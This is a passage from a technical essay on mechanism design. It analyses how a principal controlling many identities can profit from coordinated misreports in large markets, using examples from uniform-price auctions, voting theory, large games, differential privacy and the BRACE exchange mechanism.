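Suppose that in large markets each type's outcome is approximately a fixed function of the empirical distribution of reports, and that this function is continuous at m. As n grows, the fractions of the other participants' reports approach their expected values. The principal's reports shift the overall fractions by at most k/n, so if k/n tends to zero, the fractions stay close to those values whether or not she lies. By continuity, the outcome is almost the same in both cases, and her gain per identity tends to zero.

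For example, if the price in dollars equals the fraction of bidders who report a high value, a principal with 5% of the reports can move it by at most five cents, and one with 0.5% can move it by at most half a cent. Here k matters only through the share k/n, so there is no need to compare it with √n.

Theorem 1 does not require continuity, because a single bidder is unlikely to make the price jump. A principal with enough identities is much more likely to do so.

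### A tie between two prices

In one example of a uniform-price auction, each bidder wants ten units and values them at $1 or $2 each, with equal probability. The seller offers five units per bidder. Only bidders who report a value of $2 will buy at that price, so they demand enough to buy the whole supply only if they make up at least half of all bidders. If they do, the price is $2. Otherwise it is $1.

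Expected demand at $2 equals supply, so each price has a probability of about one half, however large the market is. A high-value bidder earns a surplus of $10 at the low price and nothing at the high price, so its expected surplus is $5. Low-value bidders earn nothing at either price.

A single high-value bidder among 10,000 has no reason to understate her demand. If she asks for nine units, she loses a dollar of surplus about half the time, or 50 cents on average. Her lie lowers the price only if exactly half the bidders report a high value, which happens about 0.8% of the time, so her average gain from a lower price is about 7 cents.

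Suppose a principal owns 5√n identities, half of them with a high value. In a market of 10,000 she has 500 identities, or 5%, and 250 of these have a high value. If all 500 report truthfully, the price is low when fewer than 4,750 of the other 9,500 bidders report a high value, which happens with probability about 0.50.

If each of the principal's 250 high-value identities asks for eight units instead of ten, demand at $2 falls by 500 units, as if 50 high-value bidders had left. The price is then low when fewer than 4,800 of the other bidders report a high value. The number who do has a mean of 4,750 and a standard deviation of about 49, so the lie moves the threshold by roughly one standard deviation and raises the probability of the low price to about 0.85. Each high-value identity gets two fewer units at the low price, but its expected surplus rises from about $5 to 8 × 0.85, or about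 $6.80. The principal's total rises from about $1,240 to $1,690.

In a market of a million, she has 5,000 identities, or 0.5%. The same lie removes as much demand as 500 high-value bidders, and the standard deviation is now about 499. The probability of the low price rises to 0.84, and the surplus per high-value identity rises to about $6.70. Her share is a tenth of what it was, but her gain per identity has hardly changed. Her total gain is about ten times as large because she owns ten times as many identities.

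More generally, let the principal own c√n identities, half of them with a high value, and let each high-value identity ask for x units fewer than it wants. In a very large market, its expected surplus approaches

(10 − x) × Φ(cx/10),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the best whole number of units to request if all high-value identities make the same request.

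| Identities owned | Share when n = 1,000,000 | Units to request | Surplus per high-value identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 0.1% | 10 (truthful) | $5.00 |
| 2√n | 0.2% | 8 | $5.24 |
| 5√n | 0.5% | 8 | $6.73 |
| 10√n | 1% | 8 | $7.82 |
| 30√n | 3% | 9 | $8.99 |

In this limit, understating her demand raises her surplus per identity only if c is above √(π/2), about 1.25. With fewer identities, the units she gives up are worth more than the better chance of a low price. With 30√n identities, she gets the low price almost every time by giving up one unit in ten.

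### How special is the tie?

The example does not quite meet the conditions of SP-L because the distribution lacks full support: the auction accepts requests for eight units, but no bidder truly wants eight. To fix this, suppose that each bidder has a 1% chance of being a random type, drawn uniformly from the twenty combinations of a value of $1 or $2 and a demand of one to ten units. Otherwise her type is as before. Expected demand at $2 falls from 5 units per bidder to 4.9775, so let the seller offer exactly 4.9775 units per bidder. With a million bidders, the principal's lie then raises the surplus of her high-value identities from about $4.90 to $6.70. Theorem 1 now applies and no identity could gain much alone, but the principal still gains from the coordinated lie.

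The example does require expected demand at $2 to equal supply. Suppose the seller in the original auction offers 4.9 units per bidder instead of five. Expected demand at $2 then exceeds supply by 0.1n units. If a principal controls k identities, those with high values want 5k units in total, so withdrawing all of this demand can close the gap only if she controls at least 2% of the bidders. With 5√n identities, she controls 5% of a market of 10,000 and can still profit from withholding. Her share drops below 2% once n passes 62,500, and in markets well beyond that size the price is almost certain to be $2 whatever she reports.

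If the seller offers 5.1 units per bidder, the price in a large market is almost certain to be $1 anyway, so a party that asks for fewer units would only lose those units. In both cases, the market is protected if the party's share of the reports shrinks toward zero as the market grows, but how large the market has to be depends on how far it is from the tie.

The principal also has to know that the market is near the tie. Suppose that she considers every probability of a high value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the market of 10,000, the number of high-value reports among the other 9,500 bidders is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,500. Her lie lowers the price in only 50 of these 9,501 cases. It gains each high-value identity about 4 cents on average and costs it about a dollar, so she would report truthfully. But SP-L has to hold for distributions at a tie too, so the uniform-price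 auction fails the corresponding test for principals with 5√n identities.

### The same threshold in elections

An election has a similar jump, because a few votes can change the winner when two candidates are nearly tied. Voting researchers study how large a group must be before it is likely to have this power. Many of their results concern coalitions of separate voters, but one party controlling the same votes would have the same power to change the winner. In these results, the group usually knows how everyone else voted, whereas the principal in the auction knows only the probabilities.

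Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* assumes that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking of the candidates, independently of the others. Voters give each candidate points according to rank, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A group of k voters can change the difference between two candidates' totals by at most 2k times the points for first place, so it can change the winner only if two totals are that close. Slinko shows that, with n voters, any particular difference has a probability of at most a constant times 1/√n. The number of differences small enough to matter is proportional to k, so the chance that some group of k voters can change the winner is at most a constant times k/√n.

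Xia and Conitzer extended this to nearly all common voting rules in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008). With n^p manipulators and p below 1/2, the chance of a manipulable election is at most of order n^(p − 1/2). With p = 0.4, making the electorate a thousand times larger only halves this bound.

For groups larger than √n, *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) has the result that corresponds most closely to the auction. It considers a group much larger than √n but still a vanishing share of a large electorate whose votes are i.i.d. The group can almost always choose the winner when two or more candidates tie for the highest expected score, but it can almost never change the result when one candidate leads, because the expected lead grows in proportion to n and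 a vanishing share of the votes cannot overcome it. In the auction, the gap between demand and supply has the same effect as this lead when the seller offers 4.9 or 5.1 units per bidder.

The transition between these two regimes is gradual. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) study groups of size c√n and show that, for nearly all common rules, their chance of deciding the election rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows. They assume that every ranking has a positive probability and that every candidate keeps some fixed chance of winning, which rules out an electorate with a clear favourite. Simulations in Walsh's *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) are consistent with this result: a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time.

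Mossel and colleagues' argument for large c also applies to prices, because it requires only an anonymous rule with finitely many outcomes. If an outcome has a fixed positive probability in markets of every size, a random list of reports is very likely to be within a few multiples of √n changes of a list that produces it. The outcome of an anonymous mechanism does not depend on who submitted which report, so a group with enough members of every type can make all the changes itself. Therefore, if the price remains uncertain in arbitrarily large markets, a group of c√n identities that knows the other reports can almost always bring about any of the likely prices when c is large enough.

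The constant in their theorem is loose. In a vote among n voters between two equally popular candidates, the theorem guarantees that a group of about 91√n voters has a 90% chance of controlling the outcome. A direct calculation shows that about 1.6√n voters are enough.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) gives the most precise result. For many common rules and i.i.d. uniform votes, the chance that some coalition of at most B voters can manipulate the election is bounded above and below by terms of order B/√n until B reaches √n. Each additional member therefore adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Making the last-placed candidate win is harder, because all m candidates must be nearly tied. Under most scoring rules, its chance is of order (B/√n)^(m − 1). With four candidates and B = √n/10, that is of order one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for an ordinary manipulation.

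The √n threshold depends on people voting independently with known probabilities. In *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances to Influence an Election*, Slinko assumes instead that all possible vote counts are equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing the probabilities of the rankings at random and then having people vote independently. Close elections are rarer under this assumption, just as a principal who does not know how common high values are considers the tie in the auction unlikely. The chance that k of the n voters can influence the result is then at most a constant times k/n, so a group needs a substantial fraction of the electorate to have much power.

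These results all concern growing numbers of voters. Dey and Narahari (2014), in *Asymptotic Collusion-Proofness of Voting Rules*, keep the number of voters fixed, let the number of candidates grow, and find no comparable threshold. Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, manipulation by one voter becomes unlikely if ties go in her favour, but manipulation by two or more does not.

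### Coalitions in large games

Game theorists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which players choose actions instead of reporting preferences. In *Fault tolerance in large games*, Gradwohl and Reingold (2014) ask whether an equilibrium survives when some players behave irrationally or collude. An equilibrium tolerates t faults if no player can gain more than ε by changing her action, whatever any t other players do.

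How far a group can shift the outcome again depends on continuity. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) illustrate this in *Large Games* with a game in which people decide whether to stay at home during a pandemic. Staying at home has a fixed value, and going out is worth 1 − p, where p is the fraction of other people who are out. With 10,001 players, if one player changes her mind, the value of going out changes by 1/10,000 for the others, and 500 unexpected decisions change it by only 0.05. Gradwohl and Reingold proved that in games like this, where there are n players and one player's effect on another is of order 1/n, every equilibrium tolerates a number of faults proportional to n.

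Some anonymous games do not have this property. In an example from Peretz and colleagues, some people enjoy a party only if the number of guests is even, and others only if it is odd. One more guest changes everybody's payoff, however large the party is. For anonymous games without continuity, Gradwohl and Reingold guarantee only that at least one equilibrium tolerates a number of faults proportional to √n. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) restates their result for coalitions. If the number of actions stays fixed, there is an approximate equilibrium in which no coalition of up to about √n players can gain its members more than 4ε each.

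The uniform-price auction belongs to this weaker class, since one report at a tie can change the price for everyone. The guarantees for games are therefore consistent with the example of the 5√n identities. They offer limited protection against a principal because they concern equilibria, and truthful reporting need not be the equilibrium that resists coalitions. The gain of 4ε is also per member, so a principal who owns √n identities could gain up to 4ε√n in total.

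### Adding noise on purpose

In all these cases, the randomness that hides a false report comes from the other participants. A designer can also add some. One way is to replace each report, with a small probability δ, by a random one. Peretz and colleagues show that with K ≥ 3 possible reports, one participant can then change another's expected payoff by at most about

(1 − δ) × √(K/(πnδ)),

on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the others intended to report. With 20 types, 10,000 participants and δ = 10%, this is 0.07. Unlike SP-L, this limit holds even if every opponent is certain to ask for two units at $100. But roughly one participant in ten gets the outcome for a report she did not make. The influence of k participants can still be k times as large, so for fixed δ and K this method protects only against groups smaller than √n.

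Adding noise to the result itself limits a group's influence more effectively. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar, 2007) does this with differential privacy, which computer scientists had developed to protect personal data. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing k reports one at a time then multiplies it by at most e^(kε). This bound holds whatever the other reports are, so it doesn't require reports to be independent or their distribution to have full support.

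If the noisy outcome is a price at which everyone may buy what they want, the principal can gain only by influencing the price. When she controls k identities, each gains at most e^(kε) − 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.01 for 10 identities and 0.11 for 100. For 1,000 identities it exceeds 1, so it no longer limits her gain.

Stronger protection makes the price less accurate. In the auction with values of $1 and $2, the seller could add a random number to demand at $2 before comparing the total with supply. A standard choice is to draw the number from a Laplace distribution, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|x|/s). One identity can change demand by at most ten units, so ε = 10/s. To keep the factor e^(kε) below 1.1 for a principal with 500 of 10,000 identities, s must be about 52,000 units, which is more than the supply of 50,000. For a principal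 with 5,000 of a million identities, s must be about 525,000 units, or roughly 10% of supply.

When demand and supply are close, the noise can reverse the comparison and lead the seller to set the wrong price. If they differ by d units, this happens with probability ½e^(−d/s). On average, such errors leave at most s/(2e) units, or about 0.18s, unsold or in short supply. This limit is 19% of supply in the market of 10,000 and 2% in the market of a million.

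Less noise is enough to deter the lie in the example, which changes demand by 500 units in the market of 10,000. With s = 5,000, the lie raises the probability of the low price only from 0.50 to about 0.55. Each high-value identity would then earn about $4.40 by asking for eight units, compared with $5 for reporting truthfully. The average mismatch from wrong prices is at most 2% of supply.

The guarantee fits best when the seller can produce unlimited copies, as with digital goods, which McSherry and Talwar also considered. With a fixed supply, a price that is too low causes a shortage, and the seller has to ration the units. The rationing may depend directly on the reports, and privacy of the price does not limit what a principal can gain by influencing the rationing.

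With unlimited copies, this kind of noise can protect against any principal whose share of the reports tends to zero, as long as the gain is counted per identity. This requires kε to tend to zero, so the noise has to grow faster than k. The market grows in proportion to n, so the noise can still become negligible relative to the market if k/n tends to zero. For the principal's total gain to vanish as well, k²ε has to tend to zero. The noise then has to grow faster than k², and it can remain small relative to the market only if k grows more slowly than √n.

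## The result for principals with vanishing identity shares

In the auction with values of $1 and $2, a principal with 5√n identities could gain because the price jumps at a tie. Nag studies markets in which prices respond smoothly to reports, and proves for BRACE that a principal's gain in such markets vanishes as her identity share does. The proof follows how a coordinated misreport affects prices, and how those prices affect the principal's utility.

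### How BRACE works

Simon Jantschgi, Thành Nguyen and Alexander Teytelboym introduced BRACE, short for Budget-Relaxed Approximate Competitive Equilibrium, in *Competitive Combinatorial Exchange* (2025). According to the paper's abstract on OxTalks, a listing of talks at Oxford, possible uses include organ exchanges, tuition exchanges and work-shift swaps.

The mechanism works in five steps.

1. Each identity reports its type, which consists of an endowment (what it brings to the market), a set of acceptable bundles and a ranking of those bundles. The endowment can be a lottery, such as an even chance of an early or a late shift.
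2. Each identity receives a small random amount of artificial money. These amounts add up to a fixed total, δ.
3. At any given prices, an identity's budget is the value of its endowment plus its random addition. It demands the bundle it likes best among those it can afford.
4. The mechanism finds prices at which expected demand for each good is at most 1 + δ times the supply, with equality for every good that has a positive price.
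5. It then draws an actual allocation from the resulting lotteries. Demand for a good may exceed supply in this draw, but by no more than the size of the largest acceptable bundle.

*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* describes a closely related mechanism in which participants have random budgets but no endowments. An example from that paper shows why random budgets help. Two participants both prefer good *a* to good *b*, and there is one unit of each. If both had one token, no price for *a* would clear the market, because both would buy it at a price of one token or less and neither would buy it at a higher price. Suppose instead that each has one or two tokens with equal probability. If *a* costs two tokens and *b* costs one, each participant buys *a* half the time and *b* half the time, so expected demand for each good is one unit. The mechanism can coordinate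 the draws so that exactly one participant has two tokens, and each then gets a different good.

If budgets have a continuous distribution, expected demand changes continuously with prices, so clearing prices exist by a standard fixed-point argument. For BRACE, clearing prices exist in every finite market and for every δ > 0.

BRACE is SP-L for single identities. Identities with the same endowment face the same prices and have the same distribution of budgets, so none envies another, and the gain from lying falls at the rate given in Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 1. This guarantee assumes identities cannot lie about their endowments. Nag drops that assumption because a principal may divide an endowment among several identities.

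### The definition for principals

Nag defines BRACE as SP-L at the principal level if, for every ε > 0, there is a market size n₀ such that no principal in a market of size n ≥ n₀ can raise her expected utility by more than ε through any coordinated misreport. This definition covers different cases from SP-L, despite the similar wording.

| | SP-L | Principal-level SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Who may lie | One identity | Any principal, through all her identities at once |
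| Other reports | Independent draws from a distribution m | The reports in a given sequence of markets |
| Must hold for | Every full-support m | That sequence |
| n₀ may depend on | ε and m | ε and the sequence |

The principal-level condition is more demanding because it must hold against a wider range of lies. It is also closer to an ex post condition, because the theorem compares utilities at the actual distribution of reports instead of averaging over what others might have reported. But it applies only along the given sequence, and Nag's theorem requires the distributions in that sequence to approach a limit near which demand and prices behave well.

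The choice of sequence therefore matters, because in the uniform-price auction a result about markets with 4.9 units per bidder can leave out the tie at five units, which SP-L has to cover.

### From reports to prices

Let μ be the empirical distribution of reports when a principal reports truthfully, and ν the distribution after her coordinated misreport. Nag measures the distance between μ and ν as the smallest fraction of reports that must change to turn one into the other, so this distance is at most her identity share, s.

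Let Z(p, μ) be the list of expected excess demands for the goods, measured per identity, at prices p. Nag makes two assumptions about it. The *Lipschitz* assumption limits how strongly excess demand responds to reports: at fixed prices, changing a fraction d of the reports changes Z by at most L_Z × d. *Strong monotonicity* requires demand to fall when prices rise. For a single good, raising the price by one unit must lower excess demand by at least γ, which is a positive constant. For several goods, the condition is

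[Z(p, ν) − Z(q, ν)] · (p − q) ≤ −γ‖p − q‖²

for any two lists of prices p and q, where ‖p − q‖ is the distance between them.

Let p₀ be the clearing prices under μ, and p₁ those under ν. If prices stayed at p₀ after the misreport, excess demand would be off its clearing level by at most L_Z × s. Prices have to move far enough to remove this gap. Since both markets clear at the same level of excess demand, Z(p₁, ν) = Z(p₀, μ), and therefore

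γ‖p₀ − p₁‖² ≤ −[Z(p₀, ν) − Z(p₁, ν)] · (p₀ − p₁) = −[Z(p₀, ν) − Z(p₀, μ)] · (p₀ − p₁) ≤ L_Z × s × ‖p₀ − p₁‖.

Dividing by ‖p₀ − p₁‖ gives the price bound:

‖p₀ − p₁‖ ≤ (L_Z/γ) × s.

Prices move less when demand is more responsive to them, because a small adjustment is then enough to restore balance.

For the last step, Nag treats a principal's utility as a function of prices alone, which leaves out anything she could gain at unchanged prices. If a price change of size d changes her utility by at most L × d, her gain from the misreport is at most

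(L × L_Z/γ) × s.

If the same constants work for all principals and all large markets, and the largest identity share tends to zero, then the largest gain also tends to zero. This proves the positive half of Nag's Theorem 5. The other half concerns principals whose share does not tend to zero.

### A market with two goods

A larger version of the example with goods a and b shows the size of these effects. There are n identities and 0.4 units of a per identity, while b is free and plentiful. If all reports were truthful, 80% of identities would report preferring a and 20% would report preferring b. Each identity's budget is equally likely to be any amount between one and two tokens. At a price p in that range, an identity that prefers a can afford it with probability 2 − p. Excess demand for a is therefore 0.8 × (2 − p) − 0.4 per identity, which is zero at the market-clearing price of 1.5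 tokens.

A principal owns 1% of the identities, all of which prefer a. Half of them have no use for b, and the other half like b almost as much as a. If she reports that the second half prefer b, she loses almost nothing by lying. The fraction of identities that report a preference for a falls from 0.800 to 0.795, and the price falls to about 1.497 tokens. Each identity that wants only a now gets it with probability 0.503 instead of 0.500.

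To compare this with the price bound, we need the constants L_Z and γ. At 1.5 tokens, an identity that switches its report from a to b lowers expected demand for a by half a unit, so L_Z is 0.5. Raising the price by one token would lower demand per identity by the fraction of identities that report a preference for a. This fraction is at least 0.79 whatever the principal reports, so we can set γ to 0.79. The bound is then 0.63 × 1%, or 0.0063 tokens. The actual fall in price is about half as large because she changes only half of her reports.

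Suppose a is worth 1 to each identity that wants only a. Each of these identities then gains 0.003, and this gain shrinks in proportion to the principal's share of identities. But her total gain need not shrink. If she owns √n identities, the half that want only a gain about 0.16 in total, whether n is 10,000 or a million.

This does not contradict the theorem, because Nag's proof requires a single finite L for markets of every size. If a principal's utility is the sum over her identities, L is the number of identities that benefit from the lower price, which here grows as √n. No single L therefore works for her in every market, although one would if she cared about the average per identity. If she cares about the total, k must grow more slowly than √n, which is still a looser limit than the fourth root of n in the argument without continuity.

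### What the assumptions rule out

The Lipschitz assumption is mild. At fixed prices, replacing one identity's type with another can change only that identity's trade. If no acceptable bundle contains more than Δ units, changing a fraction d of the reports changes excess demand per identity by less than 3Δ × d. A limit on bundle size therefore prevents the unbounded changes in excess demand that Nag warns tiny changes in reports could cause without the assumption.

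Strong monotonicity is much harder to satisfy, and it rules out the tie in the auction. Demand in the auction equals supply at every price above $1 and up to $2, so demand does not fall as the price rises within that range, and no positive γ exists. Strong monotonicity can also fail in an exchange, because a rise in the price of a good makes the identities that own it richer, and they may then demand more of it.

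The random additions to budgets do not guarantee strong monotonicity either. Each identity receives at most δ in artificial money, so with finitely many types and a small δ, there are prices at which this money never affects whether an identity can afford a bundle. Small changes around those prices leave everyone's demand the same, so strong monotonicity fails for some pairs of prices, although Nag's wording requires it for every pair. However, the proof uses it only for the clearing prices before and after the misreport. In the market for a and b, it holds at prices between one and two tokens but fails below one, where everybody can afford a.

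Nag also assumes that exactly one list of prices clears the market. If several did, the outcome would depend on which one the mechanism used, and a small misreport might change that. The assumption requires every good to clear exactly, whereas BRACE allows leftovers of a free good, such as b, but a small change to the proof covers this case. Another part of the assumption, about the matrix of price slopes, has the wrong sign as printed and would make demand slope upward, but the proof does not use that part.

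The assumption on utility excludes sudden jumps in what a principal receives as prices change. With a fixed budget, such a jump occurs whenever a bundle becomes unaffordable, and random budgets smooth it. Making budgets less random would not change how easy manipulation is in the market for a and b. If budgets ranged only from 1.45 to 1.55 tokens, a given price change would have ten times the effect on the chance of affording a. But demand would also respond ten times as strongly, so the lie would move the price only a tenth as far.

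### When the market may fall in the bad region

Nag does not suppose that the assumptions hold for every list of reports. If the reports are random, let βₙ be the probability that their distribution falls in the *bad region*, where excess demand fails to meet the conditions. Nag's Lemma 1 assumes that a misreport changing a fraction α of the reports gains at most C × α outside this region. It also assumes that utility always lies between −M and M. The expected gain is then at most

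C × α × (1 − βₙ) + 2M × βₙ.

For example, with C = 0.63, α = 1%, M = 1 and a 0.1% chance of a bad distribution, the bound is 0.0063 + 0.0020 = 0.0083. If α and βₙ both tend to zero while C and M stay fixed, the expected gain also tends to zero.

Nag leaves open whether βₙ tends to zero. In the auction, the answer depends on both the principal and the market. The linear bound fails at any distribution from which she can push the market across the tie, even if the distribution itself is harmless, so the bad region has to include all such distributions. For the principal with 5√n identities, βₙ does not tend to zero, because her lie changes the price about a third of the time however large the market is.

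For a single bidder, βₙ vanishes even at the tie. With 4.9 units per bidder, βₙ vanishes for any principal whose share tends to zero. Lemma 1 is therefore consistent with the √n threshold, but to apply it, one must separately calculate how often the principal can reach a jump.

### Continuity in earlier work

Long before BRACE, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) used continuity of prices as one of two alternative conditions for limiting manipulation. Their result covers a single consumer, but the same condition prevents a group with a vanishing share from moving prices much. In 1997, Matthew Jackson and Alejandro Manelli gave conditions under which traders' strategic announcements in a large finite economy still lead to an approximately competitive outcome.

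In *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, Mas-Colell and Vives (1993) study exchange economies with private information and test the robustness of their results. Their mechanisms rely on prior information about the distribution of traders' characteristics. In *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, Córdoba and Hammond (1998) construct mechanisms that use only the traders' reports. "Walrasian" means that everyone trades at common prices that clear the market.

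Córdoba and Hammond consider divisible goods and traders with smooth preferences, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. An equilibrium is *regular* if the matrix describing how average excess demand responds to prices is invertible. With two goods, this means that the excess demand curve is not flat where it crosses zero. Regularity is much weaker than strong monotonicity because it allows several equilibria, and demand may even slope upward at some of them.

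When there are several equilibria, a mechanism needs a rule for selecting one. Córdoba and Hammond show that some rule makes prices vary continuously on an *open and dense* set of distributions. If a distribution is in this set, so are all distributions close enough to it, and every distribution outside the set is arbitrarily close to some inside it. Discontinuities are therefore exceptional, but they can still matter for a criterion such as SP-L, which has to hold for exceptional distributions too.

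The mechanism divides the traders into two groups of about equal size and sets one trader aside to balance the market. It calculates clearing prices for each group from that group's reports, then offers them, with small adjustments, to the other group. A trader's report therefore has no effect on the prices she faces. The balancing trader takes whatever trades are needed to make the totals match, or vetoes all trade if she would be worse off.

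Prices calculated from one group will not exactly balance trade in the other. To make a veto unlikely, the mechanism adjusts the prices and adds small transaction fees, so that the traders in both groups together offer slightly more of every good than they demand. With one permitted choice of adjustment, the expected surplus of each good is about n^(−1/4) units per trader. For 10,000 traders, that is about 1,000 units in total, compared with random imbalances on the order of √n, or 100 units. As n grows, the surplus per trader tends to zero, but the total surplus grows faster than the random imbalances.

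A lie can benefit a trader only if it prevents a veto. Córdoba and Hammond prove that the probability of a veto tends to zero for an open and dense set of well-behaved limiting economies. With probability approaching 1, no trader can then gain anything from a unilateral lie, whereas SP-L allows a small gain. The trades of everyone except the balancing trader also approach those at the competitive prices. This is consistent with Jackson and Barbera's result that strategyproof trade is possible only in a few fixed proportions, because their theorem covers only mechanisms that are anonymous and exactly strategyproof, and Córdoba and Hammond's is neither.

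A principal with identities in both groups could evade the separation between reports and prices, since her reports in one group would affect the prices her identities in the other group face. If she owned k of the n identities, her share of either group would be at most about 2k/n. By continuity, her effect on prices vanishes as k/n goes to zero, but she might still gain a little from lying.

*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* obtains a similar guarantee for indivisible goods without assuming that small price changes have small effects. Its mechanism for large markets rounds the distribution of reports to a point on a random grid and calculates prices from the rounded distribution. As the market grows, the probability that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent tends to 1. A coarser grid makes a misreport less likely to change the prices but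 moves the allocation further from efficiency.

The same idea can limit a principal's influence on prices if the grid is coarse compared with her share. With two types, only one fraction has to be rounded. Suppose the grid points are 0.1 apart and the grid's position is uniformly random. A principal with 1% of the identities then changes the rounded distribution with probability at most 10%, and one with 0.1% does so with probability at most 1%.

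## Gains that the price bound leaves out

Nag derives a limit on a principal's gain from the price bound by assuming that one constant describes how much any principal cares about a price change, and that a misreport can benefit her only through prices. Both assumptions can fail for principals whose share shrinks toward zero.

### Many purchases at one price

A principal who lowers the price saves on every unit her identities buy, so her total gain can be large even when the price hardly moves. A market with linear demand illustrates how large the gain can be.

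Suppose a seller offers one unit of a divisible good per identity. At a price of p dollars, each of the n identities demands a − p units, where a is the same for everyone. A buyer who values x units at ax − x²/2 dollars has this demand. If all reports are truthful, the market clears at a price of a − 1 dollars, and each identity buys one unit and gains a surplus of 50 cents.

Now a principal with share s = k/n understates the demand of each of her identities by d units. Average reported demand falls by sd, so the price also falls by sd. At the new price, each of her identities would like 1 + sd units but gets d fewer. Its surplus is

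(1 + sd)²/2 − d²/2,

where d²/2 is the loss from buying too little. Subtracting the truthful surplus of 1/2 leaves a gain per identity of

sd − (1 − s²)d²/2.

The gain is largest at d = s/(1 − s²), where it equals s²/(2(1 − s²)). Her total gain is k times this amount, or about k³/(2n²) when s is small. No other misreport does better, because her reports affect her only through the price and the quantities her identities buy, and she loses least when she spreads a reduction evenly over her identities.

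The table gives the results for a market of a million identities.

| Identities owned (k) | Share | Best understatement (units) | Gain per identity | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | $0.0000005 | $0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 | $0.00005 | $0.50 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.101 | $0.00505 | $505 |

The principal's gain per identity tends to zero whenever her share of the market does, but her total gain tends to zero only if k grows more slowly than n^(2/3). If she owns exactly n^(2/3) identities, she has 10,000 in a market of a million (1%) and a million in a market of a billion (0.1%), and her total gain is about 50 cents in both. If k grows as n^0.9, her share still tends to zero, but her total gain grows without limit.

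The seller loses far more than the principal gains. A principal with 10,000 identities lowers the price by a hundredth of a cent on a million units, which costs the seller $100. About $99 of this goes to the other buyers, who pay the lower price without giving up any units. The seller's loss is about k²/n, so it approaches zero as n grows only if k grows more slowly than √n.

This is the demand reduction that Ausubel and colleagues analyse. In their model with linearly declining marginal values, bidders also stop shading their bids in the competitive limit of the uniform-price auction, but not of the pay-as-bid auction. They cite sports-card auction experiments by Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Lucking-Reiley in which demand reduction shrank with more competition but did not disappear. The linear market has the same pattern because the best understatement roughly equals the principal's share.

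### What the lie costs

In the market for goods a and b, the total gain of a principal with √n identities stayed constant as the market grew. With linear demand, the same principal's total gain is about 1/(2√n), which tends to zero. Her gain persisted in the earlier market because half of her identities liked b almost as much as a, so she lost almost nothing by switching their reports. With linear demand, each identity loses d²/2 when she understates by d, so she has to keep the lie small.

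If those identities clearly preferred a, switching their reports would benefit only a principal with a larger share. Suppose a is worth 1 to them and b is worth 0.99. An identity that reports truthfully receives a with probability 1/2, so it loses 0.005 on average by switching. The lower price makes up for this loss only if the principal's share exceeds about 1.6%, however many identities she owns.

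Restricting reports can have the same effect in the linear market. A principal with 0.1% of the identities wants to understate each demand by 0.001 units. If the mechanism accepts demands only in steps of 0.01, her smallest lie costs each identity $0.00005 and saves it only $0.00001, so she reports truthfully.

Both SP-L and Nag's theorem assume a finite set of types, which often means that any lie lowers an identity's payoff by at least some fixed amount for each unit by which it changes the identity's purchase. When this holds, a principal whose share tends to zero eventually has nothing to gain from lying, even in total, provided that prices respond smoothly and her payoff is the sum over her identities. The n^(2/3) limit applies where she can make lies as small as she likes, and the √n limit applies where some of her identities are nearly indifferent between goods.

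### Which gain to count

The gain per identity is the right measure if each false report carries its own expense or risk, such as having to forge a document or possibly losing an account. If each false report in the linear market costs 0.01% of an identity's truthful surplus, lying is profitable only for principals with more than about 1% of the identities, whatever the size of the market.

The total gain is the right measure if coordination has a fixed cost, such as a program that calculates and submits all the reports. If the program costs $500, a principal needs about 10% of a market of a million identities to recover it, but only about 1% of a market of a billion. The break-even share is proportional to n^(−1/3), so lying can become profitable in a larger market for principals whose share would have been too small in a smaller one.

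Azevedo and Budish do not face this choice, because they give each agent a utility between 0 and 1 and consider one agent at a time. The summed utility of k identities can be as large as k. Dividing the sum by k restores the 0-to-1 scale, but gains are then averages per identity, so a bound of ε on the average gain still allows a total gain of kε.

Nag compares a principal's total gain with the cost of maintaining k identities. To deter her, the condition requires this cost to cover k times the possible gain from a single identity's misreport, plus the gain from moving prices, which it counts only once. For a principal who adds up her identities' savings, the condition has to multiply the price gain by k too, which raises the required cost.

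### When prices stay the same

Nag defines a principal's utility as the expected utility of what her identities receive, but the proof ignores how false reports directly change their purchases. If her payoff is the sum of what each identity's bundle is worth to her, the omission is harmless, because at fixed prices and budgets she can do no better than report truthfully.

To see why, let vᵢ(r, p) be the value to her of what identity i receives if it reports r and prices are p. Suppose its true type is tᵢ, its false report is rᵢ, and the coordinated misreport moves prices from p₀ to p₁. Her total gain is then

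Σ [vᵢ(rᵢ, p₁) − vᵢ(tᵢ, p₁)] + Σ [vᵢ(tᵢ, p₁) − vᵢ(tᵢ, p₀)].

The sum before the plus sign is the effect of lying at the new prices. It cannot be positive, because the mechanism buys each identity the best bundle it can afford according to its report, and a truthful report therefore gets it the affordable bundle it actually likes best. The sum after the plus sign is what truthful identities would gain from the price change. The price bound limits this second sum and leaves out the first. In the linear market, the first sum is a loss of d²/2 per identity, so leaving it out overstates the gain.

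Azevedo and Budish similarly describe SP-L as meaning that truthful reporting is best for an agent who takes prices as given. This reasoning requires the mechanism to use the reports as submitted. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (Peysakhovich and Kroer, 2019) instead gives a mechanism that first alters the reported valuations so that two groups, such as men and women, appear to have the same distribution of preferences. Some people who prefer item B then receive item A, and they can get B by reporting a different type. Misreporting helps them even with a continuum of participants, where nobody can affect prices.

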